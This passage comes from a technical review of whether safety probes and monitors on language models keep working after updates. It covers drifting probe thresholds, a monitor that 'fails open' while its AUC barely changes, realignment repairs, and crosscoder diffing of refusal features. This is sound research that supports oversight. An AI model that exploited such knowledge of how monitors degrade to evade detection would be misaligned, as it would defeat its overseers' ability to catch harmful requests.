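which means that someone who knows either representation learns nothing more about the correct answer from the other. This concerns what a perfect readout could extract, and they state that the networks' actual predictions need not be identical. A newly fitted readout would work equally well on the original network and the swapped one, so the pair is functionally similar in their sense. Braun and colleagues hold each network's own readout fixed and compare what it produces.

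Almudévar and Ortega also give a practical version, which requires the second network to work as well with *Z*₁ stitched in as it does alone. This version keeps the readout fixed, but uses the same readout on both sides of the comparison. If the swapped network is the second one, a stitch that leaves the activations unchanged reproduces its wrong outputs exactly, so the pair passes again.

They also define representational similarity differently, requiring that each representation be recoverable from the other by a permitted kind of map. If affine maps are permitted, *Q* makes no difference, because *Q*⁻¹ undoes it.

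| Compared with the original | Geometry (Braun and colleagues) | Function (Braun and colleagues) | Representation, affine maps permitted (Almudévar and Ortega) | Function (Almudévar and Ortega) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed by *Q* | Different | Same | Similar | Similar |
| Readout rows swapped | Same | Different | Similar | Similar |

Both results are therefore correct. Almudévar and Ortega's definition is the relevant one for a developer who plans to train a new probe after an update, because it concerns whether a probe can still extract the information, though not whether the model uses it.

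To test their claims, Almudévar and Ortega compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers. As the layers' accuracy at reconstructing each other approached its maximum, the chance that stitching preserved at least 95% of classification accuracy approached 1. Many pairs stitched well even though they reconstructed each other poorly, because a task needs only part of the information in a layer. Similarity was consistently higher when the task was to sort images into 20 broad classes than into 100 narrow ones. Similarly, two versions of a chat model might classify the same requests as harmful even though one no longer distinguishes between kinds of harm. The experiments included no transformers, the type of network used in current language models.

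### Nearly identical outputs

Updates rarely leave outputs exactly the same, so in practice a theorem has to cover outputs that are only close. Whether close outputs imply similar final activations depends on how one measures closeness.

Lee and Kondor show that if the squared distance between the old and new models' logits averages at most *ε*², some linear map brings the old activations to within an average squared distance of *ε*²/*σ*² of the new ones. Here *σ* is the smallest change in the logits that a one-unit change in the new model's activation can cause. If *σ* is 0.1, the bound is 100*ε*².

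There is no such guarantee for Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of how much two probability distributions differ and the standard training objective in classical distillation. It weights each token's difference by the token's probability, so unlikely tokens contribute little. Suppose two models both give the top token a probability of 0.9999, but one gives two other tokens 0.00009 and 0.00001 while the other reverses these values. The KL divergence is only about 0.0002, but the logit vectors are about 3.1 apart, because each unlikely token's probability differs by a factor of nine between the models.

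Nielsen and colleagues use this weakness in a proof. They build pairs of models whose activations form a cluster for each top token. They arrange the clusters differently in the two models and move each token's readout vector with its cluster. Lengthening the readout vectors makes both models assign more probability to the same top tokens, so the KL divergence between their outputs shrinks towards zero. The activations don't change, and no linear map can match one model's to the other's.

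A later paper, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), shows that KL divergence does limit the logit distance if both models give every token a probability of at least *τ*. The squared logit distance is then at most 4(ln *τ*)²/*τ* times the KL divergence. If *τ* is one in a million, this factor is about 760 million, which is too large for the bound to be useful in practice.

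Among distilled image models, students trained to match the teacher's logits kept more of the concepts that a linear probe could read in the teacher than students trained on KL divergence did. In one experiment, a student trained on KL divergence separated visual attributes so poorly that linear probes for them had extremely low accuracy. A company that distils a model using KL divergence could get nearly the same outputs and still lose the concepts its monitors rely on.

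### Earlier layers

All these guarantees for language models apply to the final layer, where a single linear step separates the activation from the logits. Activations in earlier layers still have to pass through nonlinear layers, so two models could agree on every output without any affine map between their activations. Lee and Kondor leave open which changes are possible in these earlier layers.

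Earlier layers can also hold information that later layers don't use, as in the image model that still encoded a count after the count had stopped affecting its answer. The rank condition rules this out at the final layer, because every direction there changes some logit. At a middle layer, models with identical outputs can encode unused information in any way, or not keep it at all. A monitor that reads such information could therefore stop working after an update that changes none of the model's outputs.

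## Monitors on updated models

Real updates may change a model much less than the mathematics allows. Three studies from 2026 trained probes on one version of a model and applied them unchanged to another. Tsatsos measured how far the direction for harmfulness turned, Duan covered the widest range of updates and concepts, and Shire and Kim tracked the probe's threshold as well as its ranking of inputs. All three studies measured only external readouts and ran no causal tests, so they can't show whether the new version still uses the concept.

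### A turned direction and a working probe

Tsatsos started from four base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. Each had two successors. DeepSeek distilled one, a reasoning model, by training the base model on 800,000 examples prepared with its larger R1 model. The base model's own developer released the other, a chat model.

The probes learned to separate safe from unsafe prompts on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which both classes contain the same alarming words. The safe prompts include "How can I kill a Python process?" Tsatsos scored each probe only on types of prompt absent from its training data. A model's safety direction is its average activation on the unsafe prompts minus its average activation on the safe ones. The table gives the angle between the old and new safety directions.

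| Base model | Successor | Angle | AUC of base probe on base | AUC of base probe on successor | AUC of successor's own probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| | Chat | 33.6° | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| | Chat | 24.2° | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
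| | Chat | 17.4° | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 |
| | Chat | 17.1° | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The safety direction turned by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the old probe's AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027, with no clear relation between the angle and the change. On prompts from OR-Bench, a second benchmark not used to train the probes, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053.

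These figures slightly overstate how well the old probe works on the successors. Safe and unsafe prompts are easier to tell apart in the successors than in the base models, so the old probe can score as well as before and still miss some of the difference between the two kinds of prompt. The successor's own probe scored higher than the old one in all eight cases, by 0.006 to 0.033.

The angles also depend on how one scales the coordinates. Tsatsos divided each coordinate by its standard deviation in the base model. Without that step, the cosine between the old and new directions in the Qwen2.5-Math family ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts were held out, because a few very large coordinates dominated the cosine, as also happened in XLNet.

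### How much a rotation should cost

A simple calculation gives the loss to expect from a given angle. Suppose that the safe and unsafe prompts form two round clouds of activations, each with standard deviation *σ* in every direction, and that their centres are a distance *D* apart. The usual measure of class separation is *d*′ = *D*/*σ*. If a probe points from one centre to the other, the score of a random unsafe prompt minus that of a random safe one has mean *D* and standard deviation *σ*√2. The AUC is the probability that this difference is positive, so

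AUC = Φ(*d*′/√2),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*.

Suppose the line between the centres turns by an angle *θ* away from the probe. The probe measures only the part of *D* that lies along its weights, which is *D* cos *θ*. The spread of the scores is still *σ*, because a round cloud is equally wide in every direction. The separation under the old probe is therefore cos *θ* times what a new probe would give.

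For the distilled Llama model, *θ* is 35.1 degrees and cos *θ* is 0.82. The model's own probe has an AUC of 0.930, which corresponds to a *d*′ of 2.09. Multiplying that *d*′ by 0.82 gives 1.71, or an AUC of about 0.886. A rotation of 35 degrees should therefore lower the AUC by only about 0.04. The old probe did slightly better than predicted, with an AUC of 0.897.

On the four distilled models, the formula predicts that the old probe keeps 82% to 86% of the separation, but it kept 88% to 98%. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation was perpendicular to the probe's weights and so didn't affect its scores.

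This is compatible with the formula because the formula assumes that the probe points exactly along the old safety direction, and trained probes rarely do. Suppose the probe's weights are (1, 0, 0) and the average difference between unsafe and safe activations is (0.9, 0.44, 0). If an update changes the difference to (0.9, 0, 0.44), the safety direction has turned by 36 degrees, but the average gap between unsafe and safe scores is still 0.9 because the probe gives zero weight to the two coordinates that changed.

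The evidence for this surplus is limited. It comes from four distilled models, all made with the same recipe. The pattern did not hold for the chat models, where the old probe kept more than predicted in two cases and less in two.

The safety direction failed the strictest geometric test, which requires the same vectors in the same coordinates, although the external readout still worked. It is unclear whether the direction would pass a test that permits rotations. Tsatsos built 38 other directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", and distillation turned them by similar amounts. Either a rigid rotation of the whole space or separate changes to each direction could explain this, and the study didn't measure the angles between concepts.

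### Frequent losses after adapter fine-tuning

Duan found much larger losses from updates that look milder. Duan trained four kinds of monitor on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, at six layers each, and applied them to quantized and fine-tuned versions of the models. The study completed 2,520 cells, each a combination of model, monitor, update, layer and random seed. The seeds differ only in which 85% of the training prompts the probe saw, so there are only 504 distinct combinations, and the total of 2,520 makes the percentages look more precise than they are.

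Duan counted a fall in AUC of at least 0.05 as a large drop and called a probe unusable if its AUC ended below 0.70. After quantization, large drops occurred in 1% to 3% of cells, depending on the method, and no probe became unusable. After fine-tuning with LoRA adapters, large drops occurred in 43% of cells, and about one probe in seven became unusable. Merging the adapter into the weights made almost no difference, so the loss comes from the change in the weights rather than how the model is served.

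QLoRA, which trains an adapter on a quantized model, had the highest rate, at 54%. But the QLoRA condition used only a safety adapter, while the LoRA figure is an average over safety, privacy and general instruction adapters, so some of the gap between the two methods may come from what the adapters learned.

The monitors differed as much as the updates did:

| Monitor | Median AUC before | Median change | Approximate share of separation lost | Large drops | Unusable |
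|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy (personal information in the text) | 0.848 | −0.089 | 31% | 57% | 28% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | 12% | 36% | 4% |
| High-stakes situations (synthetic prompts) | 0.983 | −0.014 | 12% | 21% | 4% |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | −0.005 | 8% | 8% | 0% |

The fourth column comes from applying the formula AUC = Φ(*d*′/√2) to the two medians before it. The conversion is rough, but it shows that the gap between the best and worst monitors is partly an effect of the AUC scale. For its AUC to fall by 0.05, a monitor that starts at 0.993 has to lose about 35% of its class separation, whereas one that starts at 0.848 has to lose only 19%. Privacy is still clearly the worst case. Duan suggests that personal information is a narrow property, represented along low-variance directions that fine-tuning can easily displace. Another possible explanation is that two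 of the seven fine-tuning conditions trained the model to rewrite text containing personal information. The study tested neither explanation.

The most stable monitor is misleadingly named "refusal-compliance". Its labels come from XSTest and record whether a prompt is safe, not whether the model is about to refuse. Duan concludes from the monitor's stability that retraining a behaviour need not spoil the corresponding monitor. If harmfulness and refusal have separate directions, as Zhao and colleagues argue, a simpler explanation is that the safety adapters changed how the model refuses, while the monitor was detecting harmfulness.

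Duan trained a new probe on the updated model in 42 cells, and in the median case it regained 98% of the AUC that the frozen probe had lost. The information had survived, but the geometry had changed in a way that affected a linear readout, unlike the change in the distilled models.

Duan also tried to predict the losses from facts available before the update. For a family of updates the predictor had not seen, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual changes, compared with 0.58 for the best table of averages. Most of the predictive information came from knowing which monitor, layer and update were involved. In an ablation, adding measurements of the old model's geometry, such as the distance between the two classes, raised the correlation only from 0.68 to 0.70.

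### Why the two results differ

Oddly, training on 800,000 examples disturbed a probe less than a small adapter did. The choice of concept may partly explain this. Tsatsos used only XSTest, and Duan's stable monitor was also the one trained on XSTest, with a median loss of 0.005, so the two studies roughly agree on the data they share.

This can't be the whole explanation, because Bakker and Louizos also used XSTest, and their ordinary probes lost 0.05 to 0.10 after fine-tuning on a few hundred examples. The two studies also differ in several other ways.

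| | Tsatsos | Duan |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Base models | Chat models |
| Updates | Distillation, full chat training | Quantization, small adapters |
| Prompt format | Raw text | Chat format |
| Tokens read | Average of the last eight | The last one |
| Layers | The best one for the old model | Six fixed layers, from 4 to 24 |

The layer probably matters. A developer would normally choose the layer where the probe works best, but an average over six fixed layers includes some where nobody would deploy a probe. Shire and Kim found that AUC moved by at most 0.006 at the layers they had selected but fell by up to 0.106 at other layers of the same networks.

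How well a probe transfers may also depend on the token where it is applied. In a chat-formatted prompt, the last token is where the model is about to begin its answer, and chat training is largely training in how to answer. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested probes for a text's authorship by moving them between base and post-trained models. The average loss at the tokens of the text itself was at most 0.15 in *d*′ at any depth, but the probes transferred only partially at the position where the model forms its answer.

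Both explanations are inferences, since no study has varied one factor while holding the others fixed. Shire and Kim fine-tuned a Mistral model with LoRA, read the average over all tokens at the best layer, and saw a median AUC change of −0.009, compared with −0.037 in Duan's LoRA cells. That result fits, but Shire and Kim also used a different model, different data and a different amount of training, and they don't explain the gap.

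### The same ranking with more false alarms

AUC stays the same when a change affects every score alike, and Tsatsos's results suggest such a change. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are benign. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of them.

Shire and Kim studied this directly. They set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts in the old version, kept it, and measured the error rates after 16 updates between publicly released models. Two of the updates served for two datasets each, which makes 18 comparisons. Five of them show the range of outcomes:

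| Update | False-positive rate, relative to before | Share of harmful prompts caught | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat | × 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | × 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | × 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to chat | × 1.6 | 37% → 43% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | × 0.06 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

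In the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The factor of 17.4 differs from the ratio of these two rates because it is an average of ratios over many random splits of the benign prompts.) The AUC changed by at most 0.0058 across the 18 comparisons, and a check based on Duan's criteria would have passed all 18.

Ten monitors failed closed, meaning that their false-positive rate at least doubled, and one failed open. A monitor that fails closed also catches more harmful prompts, because their scores rise too, but the extra false positives affect ordinary users. At one middle layer of the Mistral base model, the monitor flagged 5% of XSTest's safe prompts before chat training and 48% after. The monitor that failed open is more worrying for safety, because it caught half as many harmful prompts as before while its AUC changed by only 0.004.

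Shire and Kim also tried a looser threshold, aiming for a false-positive rate of 5% instead of 1%. This helped in some cases, but five monitors failed closed and the same one failed open.

The cause was mostly simple. If one takes the old benign scores, gives them the mean and standard deviation of the new ones and leaves the threshold alone, the resulting false-positive rate is close to the real one. In formula, an old score *s* becomes

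*μ*₁ + (*s* − *μ*₀)*σ*₁/*σ*₀,

where *μ*₀ and *σ*₀ are the old mean and standard deviation and *μ*₁ and *σ*₁ are the new ones. In the second half of their study, for which Shire and Kim had written down their predictions beforehand, this matched the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of 63 cases. In the 22 cases where the rate had really moved, it did so in 77%.

A small shift in a monitor's scores can cause many more false alarms. Suppose that before the update, scores on benign inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If the update raises the mean by 1, the same threshold flags about 9%. If the standard deviation also grows to 1.3, it flags about 15%.

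The update from Llama-3 to Llama-3.1 is the difficult case for the geometric test. Linear CKA between the two versions was at least 0.993 at every layer, which most people would call the same representation, yet the false-positive rate more than tripled. CKA ignores any shift that all activations share, as would a rotation test that permits shifts. The concept's position relative to other concepts may well be unchanged after such a shift, but a fixed threshold depends on its absolute position.

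Perpendicular movement is also less harmless than the distilled models suggest. Shire and Kim fine-tuned the Mistral base model for 100 steps on general instructions and, separately, on safety data. At the layer they had selected, the average benign activation moved by 17 units after the general training and 22 after the safety training, measured in standard deviations of the coordinates. Both shifts were nearly at right angles to the probe, with cosines of −0.001 and 0.035. Because the shifts were so long, even a slight tilt towards the probe could change the scores. The movement along the probe's direction was about 0.02 units (17 × 0.001) after the general training and 0.8 units (22 × 0.035) after the safety training. At the worst layer, the false-positive rate reached 1.4 times its target after the general training and 10.5 times after the safety training. The errors were largest after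 only 25 steps.

### The step from base model to chat model

Nine comparisons began with a base model and fed raw text to both versions, and the monitor failed closed in eight of them. The other nine mostly updated models that already had chat training, and there two monitors failed closed and one failed open. Shire and Kim warn against attributing this difference to the kind of update, because the models in the second group also received their prompts in chat format.

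Other evidence points the same way, though. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, followed by training on preferences between answers and sometimes by reinforcement learning. In OLMo-2-7B, an open model whose developers released every stage, Shire and Kim found that the false-positive rate rose almost sixfold at the supervised stage and by about 5% at each of the next two. (The supervised stage is also where the prompt format changed.)

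*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on other Olmo models, at each stage of training, to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. The probe directions from the later stages were within 4 degrees of one another (cosines of at least 0.998). The base model's direction was about 44 degrees from these in the 7-billion-parameter model and 34 degrees in the larger one. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos examined models trained from their bases by reinforcement learning alone. Their activations had cosines of at least 0.9998 with those of the base models, so the models had changed too little to test a probe properly.

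Shire and Kim summarise two anonymous submissions from October 2026 that report similar patterns. *The Base Case* trained probes on the base and post-trained stages of OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B, with thresholds set for a 5% false-positive rate. The ranking of prompts was preserved, but the thresholds drifted, and they drifted less after updates to a post-trained model than after updates to the base. *Fighting the Drift* carried probes through the post-training of OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-4B and compared them with probes refitted at each stage. Most of the gap between the carried and refitted probes appeared after the supervised stage.

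### Realignment and new thresholds

A developer who still has the old model can try to repair a probe without labelling anything. Realignment runs the same unlabelled prompts through both versions and looks for a matrix *A* that turns the new activations *h*′ back into the old ones *h*, for example by minimising the sum of ‖*Ah*′ − *h*‖² over the prompts. The old probe then reads *Ah*′ instead of *h*′:

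*s* = *w*·(*Ah*′) + *b*.

Duan tried realignment on 216 cells and repaired all 111 that needed it. A repair counted if it recovered half of the lost AUC or brought the AUC above 0.70, which is a low standard, but the actual recoveries were better than that. Privacy monitors had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUC and returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. Random rotations and maps fitted on mismatched pairs of prompts made the probes much worse, so the method was using a real correspondence between the two versions of the model.

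These repairs are the best evidence in the three studies that a concept can pass a loose geometric test after an update. If a single map, fitted on prompts chosen without regard to the concept, makes the old probe work again, then that map relates the old and new representations at least along the probe's direction. The repairs are not evidence that the rest of the layer matches.

*Fighting the Drift* reported more mixed results. Realignment closed much of the performance gap between the original probe and a refitted one, but it could level off below the refitted probe's performance or even make the original probe worse.

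Shire and Kim applied a stricter standard, which required realignment to bring the false-positive rate back to within a factor of 1.5 of its target. They tested 27 cases, nine of which were their own fine-tunes. With ridge regression, which keeps the entries of *A* small, the rate was outside that range in all 27 cases. With *A* restricted to rotations and reflections, it was outside in 13. The AUC was fine in every case, both before and after realignment. A likely reason for the failures, though the study doesn't establish this, is that realignment minimises the average error over whole activations, while a 1% threshold depends on the few benign prompts with the highest scores. Ridge regression also tends to pull its predictions towards the average, which would change the spread of the scores.

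Setting a new threshold worked much better. The developer keeps the old probe, runs 1,000 stored benign prompts through the new version, and sets the threshold at the score that 1% of them reach. In each of the nine comparisons in the first group, where most of the failures had occurred, this returned the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. *The Base Case* reset its threshold in a similar way and found that the method works only if the benign prompts come from the same population as those used to set the original threshold.

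Resetting the threshold can't restore detection that the probe has lost. After the Mistral base-to-chat update, the share of harmful prompts caught by the monitor with a reset threshold fell from 40% to 35% on one dataset and from 71% to 63% on the other. In the other seven comparisons, detection stayed close to its old level or improved.

Developers can also use the stored prompts to check whether a monitor needs repair. Counting how many of these prompts exceed the old threshold identified 94% of the damaged cases across the first group's layers and gave false alarms in 11% of the undamaged ones. The AUC-based check identified 2% of the damaged cases.

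### Working monitors on models that behave differently

Even if a monitor has the right ranking and false-positive rate, that doesn't show whether the model still acts on the concept. Shire and Kim describe another anonymous submission, on harm probes in compressed models, which found that a probe can keep its AUC after compression, but that this doesn't guarantee the model still refuses harmful requests.

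The same separation appears during training. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed an Olmo model through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on programming tasks and tested whether it could recall an obligation from its context. The model's accuracy fell from 59% to 51%, and by the late steps it no longer preferred the right answer. A probe refitted during training showed no trend. A developer who watched only the probe would have had no sign that the model was using the information less well, although the lack of a trend doesn't prove that the model held exactly as much information as before.

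## Features that persist while their use changes

A probe can only follow a property that someone has labelled. An update may also alter unlabelled concepts, so researchers use sparse autoencoders and similar learned dictionaries, which need no labels, to compare versions of a model. A dictionary can show that a feature is still present after an update, but researchers need further evidence to show that the same inputs still trigger it or that it still has the same effect.

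### How dictionaries match features

The encoder of a sparse autoencoder computes how strongly each feature fires on an activation *h*, and the decoder rebuilds *h* by adding up the features' directions *d*ᵢ in those proportions:

*f* = ReLU(*Wh* + *b*), *ĥ* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *c*.

Only a few strengths *f*ᵢ are above zero for any one input, so each feature has a trigger (the inputs on which it fires) as well as a direction. The dictionary contains no information about the feature's effect, which depends on the model's later layers.

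Two dictionaries trained separately have no common numbering, so feature 500 in one has nothing to do with feature 500 in the other. The simplest way around this is to apply the old version's dictionary to the new version unchanged. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, instead fine-tune the old dictionary and track how its features change. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for both versions at once. It reads the old activation *h* and the new activation *h*′ for the same input, and computes a single set of strengths from both:

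*f* = ReLU(*Wh* + *W*′*h*′ + *b*).

It then rebuilds each activation from the same strengths but with separate directions, *d*ᵢ for the old version and *d*′ᵢ for the new one. Training minimises

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + ‖*h*′ − *ĥ*′‖² + *λ* Σ *f*ᵢ(‖*d*ᵢ‖ + ‖*d*′ᵢ‖).

The first two terms measure the reconstruction error in each version. The last term charges for every active feature in proportion to the length of its directions, and *λ* sets the price. If a feature is useless in one version, training shrinks its direction there towards zero. Researchers therefore sort features by the relative decoder norm,

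*r*ᵢ = ‖*d*′ᵢ‖ / (‖*d*ᵢ‖ + ‖*d*′ᵢ‖),

which is near 0 for features found only in the old version, near 1 for features found only in the new one, and near 0.5 for shared features.

The relative decoder norm does not measure angles. A feature with the direction (3, 4) in the old version and (4, −3) in the new one has length 5 in both, so *r* is exactly 0.5 and the feature counts as shared, although its direction has turned by 90 degrees. This is deliberate. Lindsey and colleagues contrast crosscoders, which treat features as the same if they fire on the same data, with an earlier method that required the same direction. Firing on the same data is the input half of the causal-role test. But a crosscoder builds this sameness in instead of testing for it, because it gives each feature only one strength per input, whichever version the evidence came from.

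Shared features change direction during training. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models with snapshots released from throughout training. In the model with 160 million parameters, most features had nearly perpendicular directions before and after step 1,000, and their directions continued to change after that, but more slowly. Part of the sharp change may be noise, since many features only begin to form around that step and a barely present feature has no well-defined direction.

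Fine-tuning usually rotates feature directions less. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. With the standard crosscoder, 90% of shared features had a cosine above 0.9 between their base and chat directions (an angle of less than about 26 degrees). With a crosscoder trained differently, only 61% did. The models were the same in both cases, so the measured rotation depends partly on the crosscoder's training.

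### Old features in new contexts

In 2024, researchers found that dictionaries trained on the base versions of Mistral-7B and a small Qwen model could reconstruct the chat versions' activations almost as well as dictionaries trained on the chat versions. To get this result, they had to exclude unusually large activations, which made up less than 1% of the total. The dictionaries did not transfer well for the first Gemma 2B model, whose base and chat weights differed far more than is usual. The researchers took the successful transfers as a sign that base and chat activations are often very similar.

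Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, argue that similarity is only part of the explanation. They propose that fine-tuning keeps the old features but changes when they fire and how strongly, which they call feature drift. (Lindsey and colleagues use the same phrase for a change in a feature's direction from one layer to another.)

Researchers trained dictionaries of 65,536 features on six base models from the Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three layers each, with 100 features active at a time. The share of variance that the dictionaries failed to explain rose by about 5% when the input changed from ordinary text to chat data, and by another 2% to 3% when the chat model replaced the base model. The Qwen dictionaries lost very little, perhaps because the base models' training data already included many conversations.

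Galichin and colleagues then looked at tokens on which the two versions clearly disagreed, with a cosine below 0.9 between the base and chat activations. These made up 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. For each one, they compared the dictionary's error on the chat activation with the distance between the two activations:

explained ratio = ‖*h*′ − *ĥ*′‖² / ‖*h*′ − *h*‖².

The ratio ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so the old dictionary's reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the base activation was. The intersection ratio, which is the number of features active in both versions divided by the number active in either, ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. If each version had 100 active features, only about 18 to 67 of them would be the same.

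These numbers support drift, but less strongly than they seem to. Selecting tokens on which the activations had diverged enlarges the denominator of the explained ratio, which lowers the ratio. The overlap has the same weakness as Chopra's comparison of feature strengths, because a small movement can switch a feature off. Galichin and colleagues don't report how much overlap would remain after a small random disturbance. An old dictionary can also describe new activations using only old features, so a feature created by fine-tuning would appear as a mixture of old ones or as part of the unexplained remainder.

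Their study of refusal is better evidence. In Gemma-2-2B, they defined the refusal direction as the difference between the chat model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. They then ranked the dictionary's features by how much more strongly each fired on harmful requests than on harmless ones, first in the base model and then in the chat model. The two top-64 lists had only five features in common. They used the features in each list to approximate the refusal direction as closely as possible, and intervened on the chat model with each approximation.

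| Top 64 features chosen from | Cosine with the refusal direction | Safe replies to harmful requests after ablation | Refusals of harmless requests after adding the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 0.51 | About 10% | About 50% |
| Base model | 0.34 | About 70% | Under 5% |

Without any intervention, the chat model gave safe replies to essentially all the harmful requests. The features that control refusal in the chat model therefore have directions in the base model's dictionary, but most of them are not among those that respond most strongly to harmful requests in the base model. Some of the difference may arise because only the chat model received the prompts in chat format.

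Labels given to features in the base model could mislead a developer after the update. A feature labelled "harmful request" might no longer be among those that respond most to harmful requests, and a feature labelled as something else might now help produce refusals. Comparing the features' directions would not reveal either change, because the dictionary holds the directions fixed.

### Features wrongly classed as new

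By contrast, crosscoders seemed to show that chat training adds many features that the base model lacks. Minder and colleagues trained a standard crosscoder with 73,728 features on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B's base and chat versions. Using a slight variant of the relative decoder norm, they found 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat model. Most of these turned out to be artefacts of the training loss, which can hide a feature's presence in the base model in two ways.

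A crosscoder can make a feature that both models share look new, an error called complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature fires with strength 1 and adds 1 unit to the chat activation but only 0.3 units to the base activation. If *λ* is 0.6, training sets the length *n* of each direction to minimise (*a* − *n*)² + 0.6*n*, where *a* is the true contribution. The best length is *a* − 0.3, or zero if that is negative. The chat direction gets a length of 0.7 and the base direction gets zero, so *r* is 1 and the feature looks entirely new, even though the base model represents it at 30% of the chat model's strength.

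Latent decoupling happens because the crosscoder's penalty is the same for one shared feature as for a base-only feature and a chat-only feature that fire on the same inputs. The shared feature adds *f*(‖*d*‖ + ‖*d*′‖) to the penalty, and the two separate features add *f*‖*d*‖ + *f*‖*d*′‖. The crosscoder may therefore record an unchanged concept as one feature lost and another gained.

Minder and colleagues developed a check called latent scaling to detect both errors. For a supposedly new feature, it finds the multiple *β* of the feature's contribution *fd*′ that best fits the base activations *h*, by minimising the sum of ‖*βfd*′ − *h*‖² over many inputs. It does the same for the chat activations and divides the first multiple by the second. A result near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a result near 1 means both versions have it equally. The same calculation detects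 shrinkage when applied to the crosscoder's reconstruction error, and decoupling when applied to its reconstruction.

They also switched to a BatchTopK crosscoder, which is trained by keeping a fixed number of the strongest feature activations in each batch of inputs and setting the rest to zero. This method doesn't penalize the length of directions, so small contributions can survive. Splitting a concept into two features is wasteful because it uses two of the kept activations instead of one.

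| Update | "New" features, standard crosscoder | Of these, false | "New" features, BatchTopK | Of these, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, base to chat | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base to chat | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, base to chat | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma-2-2B chat, medical fine-tuning | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen-1.5B reasoning model, further reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

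Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that features exclusive to one model are hard to interpret because they tend to fire often and on unrelated things. The artefacts may also help explain this, since in the standard crosscoder that Minder and colleagues trained, the supposedly new features with the worst artefacts were the hardest to interpret.

However, the BatchTopK figures may be too low. Because one set of features has to serve both models, a feature that helps a little in both can displace one that helps a lot in only one. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, avoid this by reserving some features for each model from the start. On synthetic data with known concepts, their version found more of the concepts that were truly exclusive to one model, but usually with more false positives.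 They consider this a good trade-off for safety audits, where missing a new feature is worse than investigating a false one. False positives do more harm when the question is whether an old finding still applies, because each one wrongly suggests that a concept has disappeared.

### The same direction with different triggers

Among the features that Gemma appeared to lose or gain, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of a base-only and a chat-only feature with nearly the same direction (cosine above 0.9). Some pairs fired together, as decoupling would predict. But about 60% fired mainly in different contexts, and a few almost never fired strongly on the same input. In those cases, both versions of the model seem to represent the concept in the same way but use it on different occasions, so a geometric test on the direction would not detect the change in use.

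A crosscoder has no good way to represent a feature that persists while its use changes. Suppose a harmfulness feature fires on questions about weapons in the old version, and on both weapons and insults in the new one. Since a crosscoder feature has only one strength per input, it can't fire on insults in one version without firing on them in the other. The best the crosscoder can do is represent the change as a shared feature for weapons and a new feature for insults, both with the same direction. One could equally say that the old concept has widened. Minder and colleagues acknowledge as a significant limitation that their method can't distinguish a newly learned feature from an old one that now fires on other inputs.

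The limitation affects refusal in particular. Their BatchTopK crosscoder found several chat-only features connected with refusal in Gemma-2-2B, including one for requests for harmful instructions and another for stereotypes. Galichin and colleagues, studying the same model two layers later, approximated the refusal direction with features from the base model's dictionary. Both results can be right, since old directions that fire on new inputs could produce either description. Alternatively, fine-tuning may have created something new that the old dictionary only approximated, as a cosine of 0.51 leaves much unexplained.

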